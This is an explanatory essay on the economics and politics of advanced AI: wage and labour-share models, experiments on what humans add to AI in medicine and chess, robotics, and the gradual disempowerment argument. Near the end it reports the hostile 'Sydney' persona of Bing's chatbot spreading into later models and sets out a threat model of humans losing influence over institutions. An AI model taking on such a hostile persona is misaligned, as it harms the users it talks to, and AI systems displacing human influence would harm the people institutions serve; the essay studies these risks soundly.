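Economists usually answer fears about machines that are better at everything with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to AGI, whose capacity would also be limited. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare it to people trading with ants, and suggest that Restrepo's paper formalises this argument mathematically. By this reasoning, the machines should specialise and permanently leave some essential work to people.

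Restrepo accepts that compute is scarce but denies that machines would leave any essential work entirely to people. If machines generated electricity and only people repaired the lines, generation could grow a thousandfold with no increase in repairs, and most of the extra electricity would never reach anyone. Ricardo's principle doesn't require such a split, because when one trading partner is vastly larger, it makes both goods and only the smaller one specialises.

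Comparative advantage still determines what people do, because each person is most useful in the task where she saves the most compute, but it doesn't guarantee her a decent wage. One comment on the LessWrong post describes a hypothetical world where robots can do any job at a twentieth of the cost of a person. People could presumably still find work there, at about a twentieth of their present pay.

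### From a product to a sum

A hypothetical town of 100 people illustrates how full automation affects output and wages. The town produces food in two steps, growing and cooking. Its output, in crates a day, is the square root of the product of the amounts of growing and cooking, so it produces nothing if either is missing. Once machines have learned a task, one unit of compute does as much of it as one person. Everyone earns what one more worker would add to output, as in a competitive market.

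| Stage | Compute | Crates a day | Crates without people | Wage per person | Wages as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Machines can grow but not cook | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Machines can do both | 10,000 | 5,050 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1% |

While only people can cook, output is the square root of 10,000 × 100. Compute and labour are multiplied, so extra compute makes every cook more valuable, and without cooks there is no food. Once machines can cook, people and compute form a single pool of 10,100 units. The town produces the most by putting half the pool into growing and half into cooking, which gives an output of 0.5 × (10,000 + 100). Compute and labour are now added, so if everyone stayed at home, the town would lose 50 of its 5,050 crates.

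Restrepo proves that the same change happens under a wide range of assumptions about how tasks combine, provided that doubling all the labour and compute doubles the output. In the long run, leaving aside any supplementary work that machines don't do, output is:

Y = A × (Q + C)

Q is now all the compute in the economy, and A is the output added by one more unit of it. C is the compute needed to replace everyone, counting each person at the task where replacing her takes the most compute. Supplementary work left entirely to people adds another term, which is also bounded.

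Since C is limited by the population, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. Restrepo gets faster growth when machines also do science, because discoveries make all other work more productive. If compute grows at a rate g, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β equal to 1, compute growing by 10% a year would make output grow by 20%. Output would grow explosively only if compute did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists obstacles that could slow even this growth, including shortages of good data and of compute for experiments.

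### Wages and the labour share

When people and machines do the same work, people earn in the long run what the compute needed to replace them would cost. Their wage stays above zero because compute is scarce, and each hour a person works frees some of it for another use. People whose supplementary work is not automated earn less than this, because otherwise it would be profitable to replace them. They keep their jobs, but their wages don't rise with the economy.

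So people in this model are dispensable for growth without being worthless. By the subtraction in the first section, their contribution never quite reaches zero, and in that strict sense they never become optional. What does approach zero is the *labour share*, the part of national income paid for human work. It can't be higher than the human part of the pool:

ceiling on the labour share = C / (Q + C)

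Restrepo suggests estimating C by counting the operations a brain performs. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. At 10^17 per brain, eight billion people would perform 8 × 10^26 operations a second.

| Total compute (operations per second) | Ceiling on the labour share |
| --- | --- |
| 8 × 10^26 | 50% |
| 10^28 | about 7.4% |
| 10^30 | about 0.08% |

At 10^30, output would fall by about 0.04% if half of humanity stopped working. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

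These figures illustrate the limit case and are not a forecast. They assume that machines can already do everything. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21, so compute would have to grow 800,000-fold to reach even the first row. The results also depend heavily on the estimate for the brain. With total compute at 10^28, the ceiling is 0.8% if a brain performs 10^16 operations a second and 44% if it performs 10^18. Replacing a worker may also take more or fewer operations than her brain performs. A pocket calculator does a clerk's sums with far fewer, and a machine that learns inefficiently might need far more. Lichtenberg's article gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined, but in Restrepo's paper it is the upper estimate for one brain.

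Wages can rise while the labour share falls. In the invented town, the share halves when machines become able to grow food, but each person's wage rises tenfold. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that rich countries are in a similar position now. Using data on twelve of them, it estimates that further automation would lower the labour share and raise average wages, though wages in some sectors could fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives separate thresholds for the wage and the labour share, so an expansion of AI can move them in opposite directions.

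### Whether workers would gain

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before it. He imagines moving a small but representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they would work in the old way and produce as much as they used to. If markets are competitive, the economy already produces as much as it can, so moving them can't raise total output. Their wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as the value of what they could produce inside it.

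"Before" here means an economy with no compute at all, which is where the proof starts. In the invented town, that is the top row of the table, and the proof holds because the wage is half a crate in both the top and bottom rows. Real economies are already partly automated, so the middle row is a fairer starting point, and from there the wage falls by nine tenths. Thompson and colleagues make this objection in general terms. They think it is unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, and they cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job.

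Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such a fall. If compute is scarce, machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute. Workers move to the remaining tasks, and their pay dips and then recovers. Machines take the last task only when the wage has risen to the cost of replacing the worker, so pay does not drop suddenly. If compute is plentiful but know-how is scarce, machines take over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Workers doing the last tasks earn a premium while they are irreplaceable and lose it suddenly when those tasks are automated.

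Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the sudden kind of transition, and points out that construction workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other sites. That premium may only reflect a building boom, but it shows how well people can be paid for work machines can't yet do.

### If compute stops growing

Restrepo's claims about the labour share all assume that compute will keep growing for a very long time. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this growth can be relied on. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms could make up for some of the slowdown. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as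 22,000 times more computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have limits too, and without progress in either hardware or algorithms, more compute would cost proportionately more.

If compute stopped growing, the labour share would stop falling. If it stopped at 10^27 operations a second, the ceiling in the example above would stay at 44%. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many of the tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

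Some researchers would like future models to explain how much compute people choose to build. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, partly does this by treating investment as a decision and making rapid expansion costly. Users can change its assumptions and see how the economy's path changes.

### When physical capital lags behind

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu question a different part of Restrepo's premise, that computing and the physical means of acting on the world grow together. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), they put the two in separate sectors. The intelligence sector covers all work that can be done remotely, and the physical sector covers all work that needs a person or machine on the spot, including surgery and classroom teaching. Each sector uses its own kind of capital, and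 people can move between them.

They separate the two because their prices are falling at such different rates. By their figures, the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. The price of the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, and the decline is slowing. The total stock of capital used in American production grew by about 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024.

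In their main scenario, the sectors are complements, as a recipe and a cook are. A better recipe helps, but no recipe feeds a restaurant without somebody or something at the stove. A simple case of their equation, with invented numbers, shows the effect:

output = 2 × P × I / (P + I)

P is what the physical sector produces and I is what the intelligence sector produces. If both are 100, total output is 100. With ten times as much intelligence, total output rises to about 182. With ten thousand times as much, it is just under 200, and it cannot go above 200 unless P grows. Kording and Marinescu call this levelling-off *intelligence saturation*.

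As AI takes over the intelligence tasks in their main scenario, wages first rise because the economy produces more, then fall because so many people have moved into physical work and compete for it. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout and then level off. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that automation can help workers but only if AI vastly outperforms them. An AI that is barely better than a clerk replaces the clerk without making the rest of the economy much richer.

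People remain necessary in this world, and better software makes surgeons and porters more valuable up to a point. Kording and Marinescu recommend keeping wages up by investing in physical capital, so that people who move into physical work have good equipment.

Their evidence for saturation is mixed. They note that computers and telecommunications added at most about one percentage point a year to growth, and cite surveys in which workers who used chatbots saved only a few per cent of their time. But those surveys are from around 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves, and a small early gain might only mean that firms were slow to reorganise. The prediction also depends on how slowly the physical sector grows. If robots could build robots cheaply, P would grow as well, and the economy would move towards the one Restrepo describes. The two models therefore disagree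 more about how long people would be needed than about the eventual outcome.

### Wages below subsistence

Restrepo's guarantee that total wages won't fall assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. He acknowledges that it does not hold if production also needs something else in limited supply, because people in the zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. He doesn't think this would hurt people much as a group. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and argues that even if it didn't, wages and rents combined would still rise, and people own the land. Workers who own no land could still be worse off, because the gains in rent would go to others.

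Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, makes the pessimistic case. He starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is capital, W is land, and A is now the level of technology. AGI adds to L because it does the same work as people, and it can help build more K, but the amount of W is fixed. If labour and capital both grow by a factor k while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by k^(−c). With c at 0.1, a millionfold expansion of labour and capital would cut the wage to about a quarter of its original level.

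Better technology pushes wages up, and Barnett thinks this could outweigh the downward pressure on them for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, the scarcity of land and energy determines wages, as the scarcity of farmland did for most of history.

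Wages used to have a lower limit, because when they fell below what people needed to eat, some people died and the survivors' labour became scarcer and better paid. Machines remove that limit, because if a system that could replace a worker costs less to run per day than her food, a competitive market will pay her less than her food costs. Machine production might also compete with farming for land and so raise the price of food, as Moravec feared. Comparative advantage doesn't rule out wages below subsistence, since it implies only that people gain something from trade.

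In an article for Epoch AI, Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He calls these numbers guesses, and the article doesn't calculate them. His long-run argument is stronger than his dates, because it assumes only that technology has limits and that machines also need something scarce. He allows that laws could protect human workers and that customers might prefer to hire people. Even if wages do fall that far, he is optimistic about how people will live, because wages needn't be their only income.

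### Income without wages

If the labour share is 7.4%, the other 92.6% of income goes to the owners of the machines and the other things production needs. In the invented town, the machines bring in 5,000 crates a day. If the 100 townspeople own them equally, each receives 50.5 crates, ten times the best wage any of them ever earned. If an outsider owns them, each townsperson receives half a crate. Brain's Australian settlement resembles the first case and his dormitories the second.

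Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that wages will collapse but most people's living standards will rise sharply, because people also earn income from investments and other sources. They were writing for Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, so they have a stake in the idea. Their prediction also leaves out people with no investments. Lichtenberg cites Larry Fink's statement that 40% of Americans lack meaningful exposure to capital markets, and that the top 1% of households hold more wealth than the bottom 90%.

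People without investments would depend on transfers from the state or from charity. Restrepo mentions that a government could tax the owners of compute and pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. Either would cost little relative to what the machines produce. In the town, a tax of 1% on the machines' earnings would raise 50 crates, as much as everybody's wages put together. The models show that there would be enough money, but not whether a government that no longer needed its people's work would collect it for them.

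## Experiments and field data on what people add to machines

Restrepo and other economists assume that machines can do certain tasks, then work out the effects on output and wages. Experiments can test that assumption one task at a time. On some tasks, people already add nothing to a machine's results or make them worse. The clearest cases come from medicine and chess, where somebody can check the answers.

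### Why an experiment needs three conditions

To measure what people add to a machine, a researcher has to test people alone, the machine alone, and both together on the same task. Many studies leave out the machine alone. They can show that a doctor does better with an AI than without one, which is useful if she is going to do the job anyway, but they can't show whether the AI would do as well without her.

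Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor and an AI each look at 100 X-rays and judge whether a bone is broken.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 74 | 16 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 4 |

Alone, the doctor is right 80 times and the AI 90 times. When they work together, the doctor makes the final decision. They disagree about 22 X-rays, and she overrules the AI on 10 of them. She is right to do so in 4 cases and wrong in 6, so together they get 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 right. That is 8 more than she gets alone but 2 fewer than the AI gets alone, so the human contribution is −2.

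In a yes-or-no task like this one, she raises the score only if she is right more than half the times she overrules the AI. If she always accepted the AI's answer, the pair would score 90, and if she settled every disagreement correctly, they would score 96. She can help less as the AI improves. If it were wrong about only 2 X-rays, she could correct at most 2, and she would have to find them among 98 correct answers that she might wrongly overrule.

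### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

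That second comparison is stricter than human contribution, which compares the pair only with the machine. One research team used the same experimental design for three tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%, a human contribution of −4 points. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%, a contribution of +17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

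The averages fit that explanation. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Because the AI is the baseline in the second case, the shortfall directly estimates the effect of adding a person. It may slightly overstate the harm, because the AI will sometimes have come out ahead in an experiment by luck.

The pair trailed the better of the two by 0.27 when participants chose among fixed options, but was ahead by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work often combines an idea, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person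 made the final decision, and only three experiments divided the work into separate parts beforehand.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a follow-up by the same three researchers. It covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They had AI agents find and read the studies, which yielded 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the pair scored 0.35 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The confidence interval (0.18 to 0.52) overlaps with the earlier one, so this doesn't show that pairs have become worse, but it does suggest that better AI hasn't eliminated the problem. The agents may have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

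Human–AI pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Practice may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that most experiments gave people little chance to learn. Pairs tended to do better when participants found out whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. A radiographer who has used a system for a year may therefore know better when to overrule it than a student who started using it an hour ago.

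### Doctors with a better diagnostician at hand

In one early trial of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, adding physicians made the results much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that physicians who could consult GPT-4 about written cases scored 76%, and physicians with their usual reference works scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who could consult it.

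Later trials gave doctors more help in using the AI. For *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own diagnosis before seeing it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but again did not clearly do better than the AI alone. A trial on managing patients' care found the same, and doctors with GPT-4 also took longer.

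*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, and real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. The study randomly varied the help that 101 American physicians had from case to case. AI assistance improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored lower than those the leading models produced alone. Physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average and often left out its good suggestions.

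The physicians also thought of appropriate steps that the AI had missed. If they had added its good suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians and the AI as they used it. The physicians had useful knowledge to add, but the way they worked with the AI lowered performance more than that knowledge raised it. Following the AI's advice directly was not safe either. It could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, mostly because the advice omitted something important. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%.

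Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard Medical School, and his team ran a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. According to a conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure. Having its advice didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Clinicians would then be optional for the cases the AI read, and the number of those cases would presumably grow as the AI improved.

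Some smaller studies estimate that physicians add almost nothing to the AI's performance. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, the AI alone scored 33.80, physicians with the AI 33.62 and physicians alone 28.97, but the study used only five cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but its confidence interval is wide enough that the physicians could have helped a great deal or done considerable harm.

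*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports that raters preferred explanations of end-of-life care for families when physicians had revised an AI draft than when physicians or the AI had written them alone. The scenarios were simulated and came from a single hospital, but the result matches the earlier finding that pairs of humans and AI do better at creating things than at choosing between options.

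Data from routine hospital care are harder to interpret, because often nobody knows the right answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows disagreements between radiologists and AI over blood clots in the lungs from one scan to the next. When a radiologist had seen a clot and the AI had not, the disagreement persisted at the next scan in 31.2% of cases, and in 54.2% neither saw a clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have dissolved.

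Hospitals can also use AI successfully without finding out what their staff contribute. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of over 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the cancers found per 1,000 women from 5.0 to 6.4 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial had no group in which the AI read the scans alone. A system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its readings met the American regulator's targets in a trial of 900 people. It found 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

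### How chess teams lost their edge

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which he and his opponent could both consult a chess program. He hoped that people and computers together would play better chess than either could alone, and for some years they did. Shoresh and Loewenstein write in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) that such teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best machines in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs skilled at using chess software won the first of these tournaments, ahead of grandmasters.

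In freestyle chess, the person's main job was often to decide which program to trust when several disagreed. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen wondered whether this still helped. He noted that freestyle teams did very well in an analysis by the computer scientist Ken Regan, but that some players thought the human advantage had recently disappeared. In draughts, which computers have solved, it had disappeared long before.

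A small human advantage is hard to measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan ranks performances by the errors that two chess programs, Rybka and Houdini, find in them. If a person found a better move than either program could recognise, this method might count it as a mistake.

In 2017, a program working alone won a large freestyle chess tournament, and the best centaur, a team of human and computer, came third. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now also does the job of choosing between programs. People had thus kept contributing for at least a decade after a computer beat the best human player. People don't become optional as soon as a machine is better than any of them, as long as they can still correct some of its mistakes.

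In correspondence chess, players may take weeks over a move and can generally use programs. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top players end in draws, chiefly because both sides use such strong programs. The International Correspondence Chess Federation had to replace its rating system because so many draws gave little information about who was better. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives the same draw rate for the top programs playing one another. The match between the two figures doesn't prove that correspondence players add nothing to their programs, but it leaves little room for any contribution to show in the results.

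### Losing skill by not using it

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can erode people's skill, which the studies described so far take as given. In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's two main jobs are then watching the system and taking over when it fails.

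People are bad at monitoring automated systems, because they can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over from the machine requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of supervisors had learned by doing the work by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. So the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The staff of the hospital from the first section, who matter only during a power failure, would need regular drills in working without the machines.

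A much-discussed Polish study from 2025 seemed to show this happening. Doctors at four centres had begun using AI that marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI before and after its introduction. According to Sánchez, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Zhou (2025) reviewed the study for other specialists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, with a subtitle about whether AI could be "making us worse".

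The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations. Because it was observational, other things may have changed when the AI arrived. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against blaming AI alone. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired, and the patients may also have differed. Even if the AI did cause the fall, a comparison over a few months can't establish whether the loss lasts or whether a little practice would reverse it.

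A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
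| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, so the study found neither lost skill nor lasting learning from the AI. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty leaves room for a fall to about 23%. They also had less reason to come to rely on the AI, since it hadn't helped them. Three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase. Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible, but these two studies don't settle how strong it is in colonoscopy, let alone in other kinds of work.

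### Devices people wear or have implanted

An exoskeleton, a powered or sprung frame worn on the body, is useless without a person inside it, so it augments people more literally than a diagnostic AI does. Patrick Slade and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Nature* in 2022 that healthy people wearing a motorised boot walked 9% faster than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy over the same distance. The boot took them slightly beyond their ordinary ability. Workers who lift things or hold tools overhead use simpler frames to reduce the strain on their backs and shoulders. Exoskeletons also let people with spinal cord injuries walk again, slowly and usually with crutches.

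Robotic prostheses mostly restore function too. In *Nature Medicine* in 2024, Hyungeun Song, Hugh Herr and colleagues reported on seven people who had undergone surgery to reconnect pairs of muscles in the remaining part of an amputated leg, so that their nerves could control a motorised ankle. Their top walking speed was 41% higher than that of amputees without this surgery and matched that of people with both legs.

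Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into computer commands, are used mainly by people with severe paralysis who take part in trials. One of the best results, which Nicholas Card and colleagues published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, came from a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech unintelligible. When he tried to speak, a computer connected to 256 electrodes in his brain identified about 97% of the words correctly. He could converse at around 32 words a minute, which is a large gain for him but about a fifth of the speed of a healthy speaker.

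Whether a wearer is needed depends little on whether the device restores ability or exceeds it. A warehouse worker in an exoskeleton may lift twice as much as before and still be optional if a driverless forklift can do the same work. But the man with the implant wants to talk to his family himself, so a machine that talked to them more fluently would be no substitute.

### Robots that run without people

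Factories have had robots for decades. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024 and 542,000 new installations that year. Most weld, lift or assemble the same parts repeatedly in a space arranged for the purpose. Engineers programme them, and technicians maintain them and change their tools when the product changes.

The Japanese company Fanuc has come unusually close to running a factory without people. Its robots have been making other robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. That would pass the month-long test from the first section, but people still design the robots, deliver the parts, and come back to deal with whatever has broken or run out.

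There are far fewer humanoid robots, which might do varied work in places built for people. The research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, roughly one for every 40 industrial robots installed the year before. The American company Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over 1,250 hours of running time, and that the forearm failed most often. This is the company's own account of one repetitive job. Tesla has only just started its production line for humanoid robots, and its engineers have often steered the robots remotely in public.

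Remote operation makes it hard to tell from a demonstration how much a robot does by itself. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in 2025, it said that staff could guide the robot by remote control through chores it couldn't yet do alone. A person in another building then does the task. Waymo's driverless taxis need less help. They drive themselves, but can send remote staff a question when the software can't resolve a situation, such as which lane to take around a closed road. The service may need these staff even if they make no difference to most journeys.

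### AI systems that build AI systems

Companies that make AI report much faster progress in software than in robotics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Leading work under supervision is also different from doing it without people. Measuring the human contribution would require knowing how the same projects would have turned out without supervision.

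Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents had worked for four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to OpenAI's own measurement. Counting successes alone would have hidden this help. Some of the interventions may only have saved time, but where the agent would otherwise have failed, the whole result depended on the human.

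The contrast with robots fits Kording and Marinescu's assumption that intelligence and physical work advance at different speeds. It is less clear how soon people will be optional even in the faster sector. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is steep, but the remaining tasks may be the hardest, or may require somebody to decide what is worth doing.

### From one task to a whole society

No experiment can measure what people add to a task that a machine can't yet finish, because there is no machine-only result to compare against. Vaccaro and colleagues left such studies out of their 2024 analysis for this reason. Jobs like dressing a confused patient or repairing an old sewer are therefore unlikely to appear in the averages, however much they matter. A negative average means that people made results worse in the kinds of task researchers studied, but it doesn't show how much of a society's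 work could be done without people.

Adding up the results wouldn't give that share either, because each experiment removes people from one task and leaves them in place everywhere else. The same is true at Fanuc, where robots work alone for a month but people outside the building supply its electricity and parts and buy its products. In the NOHARM study, 29 physicians helped to write or rate the standard for judging the AI's advice, and other doctors had examined the patients and written the notes that the AI read. An AI might do well without the doctor who asked the question but badly without those who supplied the facts. Finding out whether people are optional in medicine would mean removing all of them at once, for long enough to include rare emergencies and the slow loss of skill. Nobody could run that experiment on a hospital with real patients, and there is no second society to compare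 with ours.

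## Political and social arguments about the loss of agency

Predicting how people would fare in a society that no longer needed them requires reasoning from how institutions work now and from the nearest cases in history. The economic models leave open whether governments would share the machines' output with such people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments would have less and less reason to share it, and that companies and even culture would likewise drift away from people's interests. They think this could happen without a revolt by machines or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

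### The argument from being needed

Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. Machines that can fill these roles remove the second reason. They also weaken the first, because a strike or a boycott by people nobody depends on has little effect.
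4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, machines will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. When people lose influence over one institution, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
6. So people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps for good.

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks and each owner has a sensible reason for asking. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making individual AI systems obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

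The second premise needs a qualification, because being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need from them, by striking, emigrating or refusing to fight. The people of the repair town are indispensable but get very little for it, and foreign labourers do much of the work in the Gulf states but have few rights there. Other kinds of leverage, such as owning the machines, might survive after people's labour is no longer needed.

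The economy is the clearest case. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, most of whom don't know her. They serve her because she can pay, and she can usually pay because she does work that others want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so human wants and human work guide most of what the economy does. If labour's share of GDP fell towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, she would need another source of money to buy her coffee.

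Firms would replace people because their competitors did. A company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers allow, whereas each new accountant takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, few of which apply to machines. If students and employers believe that a machine will soon do a job, they stop investing in the skill and so need the machine sooner.

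People might live well on dividends or state payments but direct a shrinking part of an economy that mostly builds and runs machines, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, much as Barnett fears. Owning capital might not protect them for ever. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed comfortable for generations, though, so the example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute.

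Kulveit and colleagues apply an idea from the study of evolution to culture. Customs, beliefs and stories compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But a custom that ruined the people who practised it tended to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect whose members had to be celibate, depended on converts and have almost vanished. AI systems that write and recommend content and respond to one another could keep a harmful idea circulating even after it had ruined the people who held it.

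The one example Kulveit and colleagues give from real AI systems is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of these, including models from other companies, can take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating. Kulveit and colleagues admit that it is also hard to tell when a culture has drifted away from people's interests, since culture partly forms those interests.

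The comparison with the Indigenous peoples of North America is more convincing. Many Indigenous artists now make more elaborate traditional work than before and reach larger audiences, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human art might similarly flourish while AI systems produced and selected most of what people saw.

States have to bargain with people whose taxes and military service they need. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought this bargaining did much to make European states responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers to turn up and soldiers to obey. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup failed after an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that robots would carry out unless somebody had built them to refuse.

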